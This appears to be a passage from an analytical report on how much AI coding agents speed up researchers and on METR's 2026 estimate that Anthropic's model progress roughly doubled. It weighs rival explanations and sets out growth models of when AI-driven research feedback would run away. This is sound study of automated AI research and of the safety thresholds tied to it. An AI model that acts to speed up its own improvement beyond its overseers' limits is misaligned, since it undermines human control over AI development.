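| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. When code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), researchers cut their coding time from half the week to about a sixth, so AI must make each hour of coding 23 times as productive for them to produce 8 times as much code. They use the time saved to do two thirds more of everything else. When code is a good substitute (σ = 2), they spend most of the week coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour explains the eightfold rise, but they do only a third as much other work as before.

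The cancellation is so close partly by luck. Near σ = 1, raising σ by one unit changes the logarithm of the uplift by about:

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M]

The bracket equals zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4. For M = 8 it is 0.08, so with β = 0.5 the uplift changes by about 2% per unit of σ. If code output rose 20-fold, the logarithm of the uplift would change by 0.37 per unit of σ, and the elasticity would matter a great deal. Researchers can't count on the method being as robust in later years, when code output may be much higher.

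The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa also calls very uncertain. The uplift is about 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and about 4.3 if they spent 70%. It exceeds 2 only if coding took up more than a third of their time.

Kwa also considers the possibility that AI speeds up low-stakes coding much more than high-stakes coding. In one example, half of all coding time before AI went to low-stakes code. AI then made low-stakes coding 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding only 2.8 times as fast, and the uplift falls to about 2.5. It ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the shares of low-stakes code that Kwa finds plausible.

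### What could bring the uplift below 2

All of these results assume that a new line of code is equivalent to an old one. In the simple Cobb-Douglas model with β at 0.5, the uplift falls below 2 only if the real rise in code output was less than fourfold, which would mean the eightfold figure overstates it by more than a factor of 2.

Wordier code could account for much of that. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a rise of about 4.4 times. Kwa's model with low-stakes and high-stakes code then gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

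Kwa doubts that the effect is much larger than this. Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the older ones. Even if the 2.5-fold rise were entirely padding, output would still have risen 3.2 times since then, which implies an uplift of about 1.8.

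Researchers may also write code that does something new but hardly helps their research. Kwa has seen METR staff build a tool to display the links between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Few people would write such code by hand. The model already accounts for some of this, since each extra unit of code in it adds less than the one before, but it could still underestimate how much of the new code has little value.

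The model also assumes that researchers use their time in the way that best serves their research, but they may write code because it has become more fun or because a manager likes to see it. Kwa relies on this assumption to rule out low values of σ. If code were useless without more of the other work, sensible researchers could at most double their code output, so Kwa infers from an eightfold rise that code must be a reasonable substitute for that work. A sceptic could reply that if code is a poor substitute for good ideas, the eightfold rise suggests that people are writing far more code than their research needs.

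Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who co-led the 2025 trial, finds a doubling for individual researchers plausible but objects to concluding so much from one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in output is closer to 2.5 times. With that increase, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of about 1.6.

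The estimate could also be too low, because the model assumes AI helps only with code. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the basic result would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Given all these arguments, an uplift between about 1.5 and 3 is reasonable for Anthropic in mid-2026. Company data on how researchers divide their time and how much of the new code stays in use would narrow that range far more than another count of lines of code.

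### Rewriting whole programs

Some of the most striking results come from projects that translate a large program into another programming language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

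The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tested the process on three files. Up to 64 copies of an unreleased Claude model then worked in parallel. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning. After 11 days, the new version passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each operating system. The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

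Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which means the project took about a hundredth of the usual working time. But he also says the team would never have spent that year and would have kept fixing bugs one by one. The rewrite was therefore worth less to the team than three years of engineering work, and the gain in value was much smaller than the saving in time. The 11 days also leave out the work after the merge, which included 11 rounds of security review and repairs to 19 known regressions (things that had worked before the rewrite).

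Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that the team shipped a million lines of code that no one had reviewed. Kelley also asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch errors in the new code when they had missed so many in the old. The tests also missed the 19 regressions, which supports Kelley's point. However, Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed any change except a faster start.

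GitHub took a slower route when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size wasn't practical before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the project covered more than 800,000 lines and took about 14.5 weeks. GitHub made the change in 128 steps, with human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. The steps averaged more than 6,000 lines each, which is a lot for a person to check closely.

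Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of AI usage. The $120,000 doesn't include the time people spent reviewing the code.

Translating an existing program suits agents unusually well because the old program already specifies what the new one should do, and existing tests can check much of the result automatically. Few projects start with so much of the design settled, so a hundredfold saving on a rewrite is weak evidence of how much agents would help in designing a new product.

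### Gains outside AI companies

Companies that don't build AI models are attempting large rewrites too. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify's mobile apps and Discord's desktop and mobile apps among recent examples. Software engineers long considered it a mistake to rewrite a working product from scratch, so the change in attitude suggests that the cost of writing code has fallen outside AI companies as well.

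Activity has also risen sharply on GitHub, where developers store their code. Anthropic reports about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) there in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. This 14-fold rise surely overstates the gain in developers' productivity, because agents can save many small changes and people can use them for projects they would otherwise have skipped.

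Earlier workplace studies had a milder version of the same problem. Those that Becker and colleagues cite found increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code, commits or completed changes. AI can raise all three without adding useful software, for example by making code longer or by leading people to split one change into several. The studies also predate the agents of 2026, so even if they overstate the gains from earlier tools, they could understate the gains from current ones.

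Many employees also spend less time coding than Kwa assumes for AI researchers. For an engineer who used to spend a fifth of the week coding, an eightfold rise in code output gives an uplift of only about 1.5 in Kwa's basic model. Meetings, product decisions and customer support take as long as before unless AI helps with them too.

Economists expect any effect on a whole company to lag behind the technology. Daron Acemoglu, quoted in Fortune, argues that firms gain from a new tool only after they reorganise their work, make other investments and train their staff. Anders Humlum, also quoted in Fortune, commented on METR's first trial that many real tasks are harder than typing a request into ChatGPT.

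Even a large gain among programmers would be hard to see in national statistics at first. Suppose software development makes up 2% of a country's output, and AI makes it 1.5 times as productive. If nothing else changes, total output rises by 1%, or about a third of a percentage point a year over three years. Ordinary changes in productivity growth could easily hide an effect of that size. Economists can therefore use national figures to test claims that AI has already transformed the whole economy, but not yet to tell whether it has made programmers 1.2 times or twice as productive.

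## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Extra code matters to a five-year forecast only if it leads to better models sooner. In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside attempt to find out whether it does. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and it attributed most of the current speedup to AI. Several forecasters shortened their timelines in response. The main dispute since then has been over what caused the speedup, because the pace of AI progress had already roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be responsible.

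### How the index combines benchmarks

METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark stays useful for long enough to replace an index, because strong models get nearly everything right on old benchmarks and weak models get nearly everything wrong on new ones. A plain average of scores would also be unfair, since different models have been tested on different benchmarks.

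The solution comes from the statistics of school exams, where examiners estimate the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI used this method to build a mathematics index on the same scale as the ECI. For a model of ability θ and a question of difficulty b:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model two units above that difficulty has an 88% chance, and one four units above has a 98% chance. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. The ECI applies the same idea to scores on whole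 benchmarks.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable. But if the index rises 10 points one year and 20 the next, its slope has doubled whatever the units. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out that a steady rise in the index goes with exponential growth in time horizons. If that relationship holds, doubling the slope of the index halves the doubling time of the horizon.

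The index becomes less reliable when models have nearly solved its benchmarks. In the formula, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys can change a strong model's score a lot. Anthropic's version, the AECI, has the same problem, because METR found that scores on the company's benchmarks are increasingly close to the maximum. But the AECI has the advantage of including models Anthropic hasn't released.

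### The faster rise in 2024

Epoch AI's index of model scores gives a sense of the earlier pace. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024. By February 2025 the best model without reasoning training, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had reached 135.8, a rise of about 9.5 points a year. GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 20 points higher in August 2025 than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in June 2024, a rise of almost 18 points a year.

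This comparison is rough because the larger figure includes both the initial jump that came with reasoning models and the steeper slope after it. The individual scores are also uncertain. The interval for the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash runs from 124.3 to 136.9, a range equal to more than a year of progress at the old pace. Establishing a trend break therefore requires scores from many models.

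Epoch AI attributes the faster rise to reasoning models, but several things changed within the same few months. Companies relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and companies used more computing power for each answer.

Progress didn't speed up on one of Epoch AI's four measures, which was based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. If so, the gains of 2024 were concentrated in the kinds of work they trained for. The evidence is thin, though, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models.

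### What METR found at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. It had to rely on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models.

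METR estimated that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

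The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the noise in the scores under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the central estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly a tripling of the pace.

Adding models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4, which means 40% extra speed instead of 90%. METR offers two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own series could be the better guide to real ability.

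METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free AI usage, most of which went to data analysis. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions, a pressure that is harder to remove.

### Anthropic's own estimate in August

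Anthropic had published a more cautious estimate three months earlier. In its August risk report, it said AI was significantly speeding up its research but not yet doubling its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The version Anthropic gave METR was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought a speedup of more than twofold was plausible.

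METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

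The exact number matters because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to it. Cotra explains that Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress that is, or is expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI. Anthropic told prospective investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

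Anthropic's August estimate and METR's estimate measure different things, so they can both be right. The AECI compares the current pace with an earlier one, while Anthropic's estimate compares the current pace with what it would be if researchers had no AI. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and would be 1.2 times as fast without AI because of other improvements. AI then multiplies the pace by about 1.6, which is less than 2 even though the pace has almost doubled. If progress would instead have slowed without AI, AI's contribution is larger than the measured acceleration.

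Anthropic had also published lower estimates in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Mowshowitz cites about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model and at least 1.5 from the September card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer internal models. All these estimates agree in direction, but they come from overlapping data at one company, so they aren't independent confirmations.

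### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, a pace 1.9 times the original includes about 0.7 from AI and about 0.2 from everything else.

METR is confident that the speedup didn't come from faster growth in training compute, but it thinks other factors unrelated to AI contributed when progress first picked up in late 2025. As Cotra summarises the argument, a mix of causes may have started the acceleration, but AI is now probably the main reason it continues.

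The reasons for that last step are mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did this to protect information that could speed up its competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. So readers who could see all of it might still disagree about the 80%.

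The public evidence about the cause is mixed. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person as in 2024, and Cotra reports that staff informally estimate a 12-fold uplift from internal models. But METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Of the 11 researchers dprkay counted in METR's report, one ranked hiring first among the causes and another ranked it in the top two. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted but that METR labelled as a factor other than AI.

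Hiring could explain an acceleration only if the research staff began to grow faster than before, or if the new people were unusually good. Anthropic was already growing during the earlier period, so the old trend includes the effect of new staff. METR has the headcount data, and publishing the growth rates would show whether staff growth had sped up.

Another check is whether AI makes researchers productive enough to account for the speedup. Anthropic's code statistics support a productivity multiplier of roughly 1.5 to 3 in mid-2026. In the simple model Cotra uses, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of this multiplier, so a multiplier of 3 makes algorithmic progress 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms account for between half and two thirds of AI progress, overall progress becomes 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. A multiplier of 1.5 makes it only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast.

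If AI accounted for 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, it would raise the pace to about 1.7 by itself. In the same model, that requires an uplift of 4 to 6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The shortfall is substantial, but it doesn't refute METR, because the code statistics are from the second quarter and Anthropic's internal models had improved by October. AI may also help with planning and analysis, or save experimental computing power by catching mistakes early. Still, the public evidence on productivity better supports an AI contribution of 1.2 to 1.5 than one of 1.7. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

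### A gain that OpenAI had already made

The most serious rival explanation, which doesn't require AI to have sped up research, comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024 and discussed METR's report in November 2026. After separating the ECI by company, nostalgebraist found that the faster rise of 2024 came from OpenAI's models. They began to improve about twice as fast around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and they soon led the field, so the industry's trend became almost the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024.

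Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models. Much as with OpenAI, progress followed a fairly straight line before the break and a steeper straight line after it. Anthropic's slope was a little higher than OpenAI's before either break and is a little higher now, which has allowed Anthropic to catch up and take the lead.

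Nostalgebraist argues that if AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress on top of the gain from reasoning training, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did originally. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, about a year apart. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's doubling, and Anthropic's may have come later simply because it got large-scale reinforcement learning working later.

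METR's lower estimate for all developers fits this account well. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's score rose by 8 points a year until September 2024 and by 16 after that, while Anthropic's rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 20 after that. If the frontier follows whichever company is improving faster, it rises by 10 points a year, then 16, then 20. It averages about 14 points a year over METR's earlier period, March 2024 to October 2025, and 20 is 1.4 times that. In this way, METR could find 1.9 at Anthropic and 1.4 for the industry even if AI assistance helped no company. The same gap could appear if AI assistance did help, but helped Anthropic more than other companies.

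The timing is harder to explain with nostalgebraist's account. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its slope changed, whereas OpenAI's faster progress began with its first reasoning models. The account could still be right if the change depends on the scale of reinforcement learning and Anthropic increased that scale only later in 2025. That is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would confirm it.

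METR's statement about training compute may not settle this question, because a company's total training compute can grow at the usual rate while a rising share goes to reinforcement learning. METR saw data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each domain, so it may have considered and rejected this possibility. If it did, the public part of its report doesn't include the reasoning.

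METR and nostalgebraist may agree about how the acceleration began, since METR also thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. They disagree about why it has lasted. METR's view requires AI to have replaced the original causes as they faded, at roughly the rate needed to keep the trend straight. This could happen, but OpenAI's history suggests a simpler explanation. Its steeper slope lasted about a year while agents were still weak, so reasoning training alone seems able to sustain a faster pace for that long. The AECI data since October 2025 also cover only about a year.

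A gain from reasoning training should eventually run out. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, forecast that the faster growth in horizons would ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. If total training compute triples each year while the compute used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold, reinforcement learning's share can go from 3% to 10% to 33% in two years. A third year at those rates would push the share past 100%, so compute for reinforcement learning can then grow only as fast as the whole budget.

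### One larger model

Some of the acceleration may instead come from a single release, Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than earlier Anthropic models. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, leaked information suggests that it belongs to a new tier of models larger than the company's Opus series. Larger models usually perform better because they take more computing power to train. If so, the jump could be temporary, and later models would improve more slowly as computing power returns to its trend. According to the same analysis, Anthropic may also optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would make the jump look larger than it was.

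A jump alone doesn't fit the data, because the unreleased models kept improving quickly afterwards. But a jump combined with a smaller change in slope is consistent with the data. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the steeper line started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to benefit from it. If AI causes 80% of the extra speed in the first fit, its contribution falls from about 0.7 to 0.5.

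METR's finding on training compute appears to conflict with this explanation. But if Mythos Preview was on Anthropic's usual compute trend, the less capable Opus 4.7, released at about the same time, must have been well below it. dprkay finds that hard to reconcile with faster algorithmic progress as the main reason for the jump. Alternatively, METR may have meant only that compute growth hadn't sped up over the whole period, which would allow for one unusually large model.

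The newer Opus models have been improving by about 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. Smaller models can't keep gaining on larger ones indefinitely, so dprkay suspects the Opus models are catching up partly by learning from Mythos's outputs, a technique called distillation. Progress in the Opus series is therefore poor evidence of how fast Anthropic is finding new ideas.

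All these fits rely on few data points. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from them, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay thinks these are different versions of the same underlying models. If so, the unreleased versions add little independent evidence about the slope. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times, but allows that the pattern could be noise. Growing help from AI would produce this kind of gradual acceleration, but the published points aren't enough to distinguish it reliably from a jump followed by a straight line.

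### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The three explanations lead to different predictions, although more than one of them could be partly right.

| Measurement | AI assistance | Reasoning training, arriving late | A larger model tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's slope during 2027 | Holds or steepens as agents improve | Eases once reinforcement learning takes a large share of compute | Falls back towards the old rate |
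| OpenAI's slope since late 2025 | Rises a second time | Stays near the level it reached in 2024 | Shows no related change |
| Capability gained for a fixed amount of training compute | Grows faster | Also grows faster | Grows at about the old rate |
| Progress on tests far from the training tasks | Probably speeds up too | Speeds up little | Jumps once |

OpenAI's slope is the most useful of these for judging whether AI assistance or late reasoning training explains the faster progress. OpenAI switched to reasoning models in 2024, and its researchers now use agents heavily. If agents are the main cause, its progress should have sped up again in 2026. OpenAI tracks its own version of the ECI, including for internal use, so it could check this directly. Naam found that OpenAI's real-world task horizon grew slowly from June to October. This is weak evidence against a second speedup, because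 it covers only a few months and measures performance on employees' tasks instead of benchmarks.

To help separate out the effect of model size, researchers can estimate how much computing power a new training method needs to match an older model's score. If that amount has been falling faster since late 2025, a larger model can't be the whole explanation. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them. Even these estimates wouldn't show who or what found the improvements, because better reinforcement learning and help from AI would both make training more efficient.

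Identifying AI's contribution requires looking at how researchers work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies track, among other things, how researchers divide their time and how research spending is split between people and computing power. If agents are taking over the work, researchers should start spending less time writing code and running experiments before progress speeds up. If the slope of the AECI rose before their work had changed much, that makes reasoning training or another cause more likely.

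Better surveys would help too. METR (2026) faulted the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and asked the company for other evidence that could give an early signal of progress. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it completely. A survey limited to whether a model can replace a researcher would miss a 1.5-fold or even twofold speedup.

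The strongest evidence would come from a company giving its newest internal model to some research teams, chosen at random, several weeks before others, and comparing how much each team's work improved the next model. Delaying access for some teams could set the company back against its competitors, and because teams share code and ideas, the difference between them would probably understate the effect. A staggered release would still be less disruptive than taking agents away from people who already depend on them, which ruined METR's second productivity trial.

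Much of the existing data could be published without new experiments. Naam says a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress is irresponsible if it withholds the evidence, and wants Anthropic to release as much detail about its internal work as OpenAI has. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep specific training methods secret. But publishing yearly growth rates for research staff and for computing power used for reinforcement learning would reveal much less than publishing the methods, and would test both the hiring explanation and nostalgebraist's.

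## When a research speedup feeds on itself and when it fades

Suppose AI has made research at Anthropic faster, as METR estimates. Two opposing effects then determine whether research keeps speeding up. Better AI adds research effort, which brings the next improvement sooner. But each improvement also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. Economists weigh these effects using a standard growth model. Most published arguments about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI improves itself, use some version of this model.

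### Research labour alone

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed amount of computing power can do. Let E be research effort. The growth rate of A, written g, is:

g = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ measures the gain from more effort. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 40% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth from a given effort. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

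Research effort (E) grows through hiring while people do the research. The software level (A) grows at a steady rate when the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as E. Researchers call λ/β the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times the software level doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Now suppose that AI does the research, so that E rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes:

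g = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is 1, growth stays exponential at a constant rate. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, for example, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes less than four months, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years. Real software would have to reach some limit before then. A λ above 1 would be odd for a human team, but it can represent AI labour that improves in quality as well as quantity.

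### Experiments as a second input

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that effort combines labour (L) and computing power for experiments (K) like this:

E = L^0.55 × K^0.45

Kwa takes these weights from an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AI supplies the labour and K stays fixed, E rises only with A^0.55. With the same λ and β, the exponent on A becomes 0.55 × 1.2 − 1, or −0.34. Each doubling then takes 1.27 times as long as the last, so adding the second input makes progress slow down instead of speeding up.

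The table shows the difference, assuming in every case that the first doubling takes one year. All of its numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings in 5 years | Years to complete 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour alone | 0.87 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Constant growth rate | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Labour weight 0.55, fixed computing power | 1.27 | 3.6 | 36 |

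With a labour weight of 0.55, growth accelerates only if 0.55 × r is above 1, which requires an r of more than 1.8.

The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1 between labour and computing power. The more general version, with L and K measured relative to their starting levels, is:

E = [0.55 × L^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.45 × K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power puts a ceiling on research effort, however much labour AI supplies. The ceiling is 2.2 times the starting effort when σ is 0.5, about 6 times when it is 0.7, and 24 times when it is 0.8. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually do almost all of the work, and the outcome approaches the case with labour alone. People who disagree modestly about σ can therefore disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

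### If computing power keeps growing

AI companies are still adding computing power, which changes the third case in the table. Growth settles at the rate where additional experiments offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, instead of fading towards zero. At that rate, in the illustrative model, 0.34 times the growth rate of software equals 0.54 times the growth rate of computing power (0.54 is 1.2 × 0.45). If computing power triples each year, software improves 5.7-fold a year. This growth is fast but doesn't accelerate, and it slows if the growth in computing power slows.

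If companies also use the new chips to run more AI researchers, labour rises with both A and K, and the calculated growth increases to nearly 50-fold a year. Such a large change from one extra assumption is a good reason not to take the model's long-run rates literally.

A feedback loop too weak to cause runaway growth can still speed up progress a lot. Davidson shows that when r for AI labour is below 1, the speedup from the loop is proportional to 1/(1 − r), because each improvement leads to a further, smaller one. If each round adds 0.66 times as much as the round before, the total is 1 + 0.66 + 0.66² and so on, or about 2.9. The total is 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. Davidson's estimate that full automation would make software progress 3.3 times as fast without runaway growth includes this effect.

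### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

Greenblatt's exponents can also convert researcher uplift into a research speedup. With computing power unchanged, the speedup is the uplift raised to the power of 0.55. Kwa's basic estimate of a 2.83-fold uplift at Anthropic would therefore make research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic's code statistics support a wider range of uplift, from 1.5 to 3, which would make research 1.25 to 1.8 times as fast.

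Cotra's conversion requires a higher uplift, 4 to 9, for a doubling, mainly because it treats better algorithms as only one part of AI progress. In both conversions, uplift means the same people working faster. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would often duplicate each other's work. A company that runs ten times as many agents therefore can't just enter 10 as the uplift in the formula.

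The growth model also shows how quickly uplift must rise to sustain a faster pace. For software to keep growing twice as fast, the logarithm of research effort must also grow twice as fast. If labour is the only input and staff numbers rise 2.4-fold a year, which is Tadepalli's baseline for leading AI companies, effort must rise about 5.6-fold a year. Hiring provides a factor of 2.4, so the uplift from AI must also grow about 2.4-fold a year. An uplift of 3 in the first year would have to reach about 7 in the second and 17 in the third to maintain the doubled pace.

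Kwa's calculation is more optimistic. If computing power rises eightfold over two years while uplift reaches 3.52, the formula makes research 5.1 times as fast. In the growth model, however, 5.1 is the increase in research effort. Progress speeds up by less, because much of the extra effort only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### What past data imply about r

On a steady path, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from historical data. Tadepalli compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Eth and Davidson. Several of these estimates use chess programs or image recognition, where it is possible to measure how much less computing power a program needs each year to reach the same performance.

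| Field | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Mostly the cost of running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

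Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges run from below 1 to above it. Only the central value for language models exceeds 1.8, the threshold in the model with fixed computing power, and its range starts well below that.

Tadepalli's figure shows why the ranges are so wide. The numerator pools four measures of how fast AI becomes more efficient. The most heavily weighted is based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. With the effect of better hardware removed, it implies a 3.2-fold gain a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Two others, from the training of language models and from image recognition, imply about 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold. The last counts only innovations that help equally at every scale and implies about 9% a year. The weighted average is about 2.5-fold.

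The denominator, growth in research effort, is no easier to choose. Tadepalli uses the growth of staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise r from 1.07 to more than 4. Adding computing power for experiments to the inputs would lower r to 0.8. With the same efficiency data, the choice of what counts as research effort can therefore determine whether r is above or below 1.

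### Innovations that need a larger scale

The 9% figure reflects a deeper problem with the numerator. Many new algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and much larger ones 4 times. If a company discovers the method and then trains far larger models, it will record a fourfold gain. During a software-driven explosion, computing power would hardly grow, so the company would gain much less from the same discovery, and an estimate of r based on past data would be too high.

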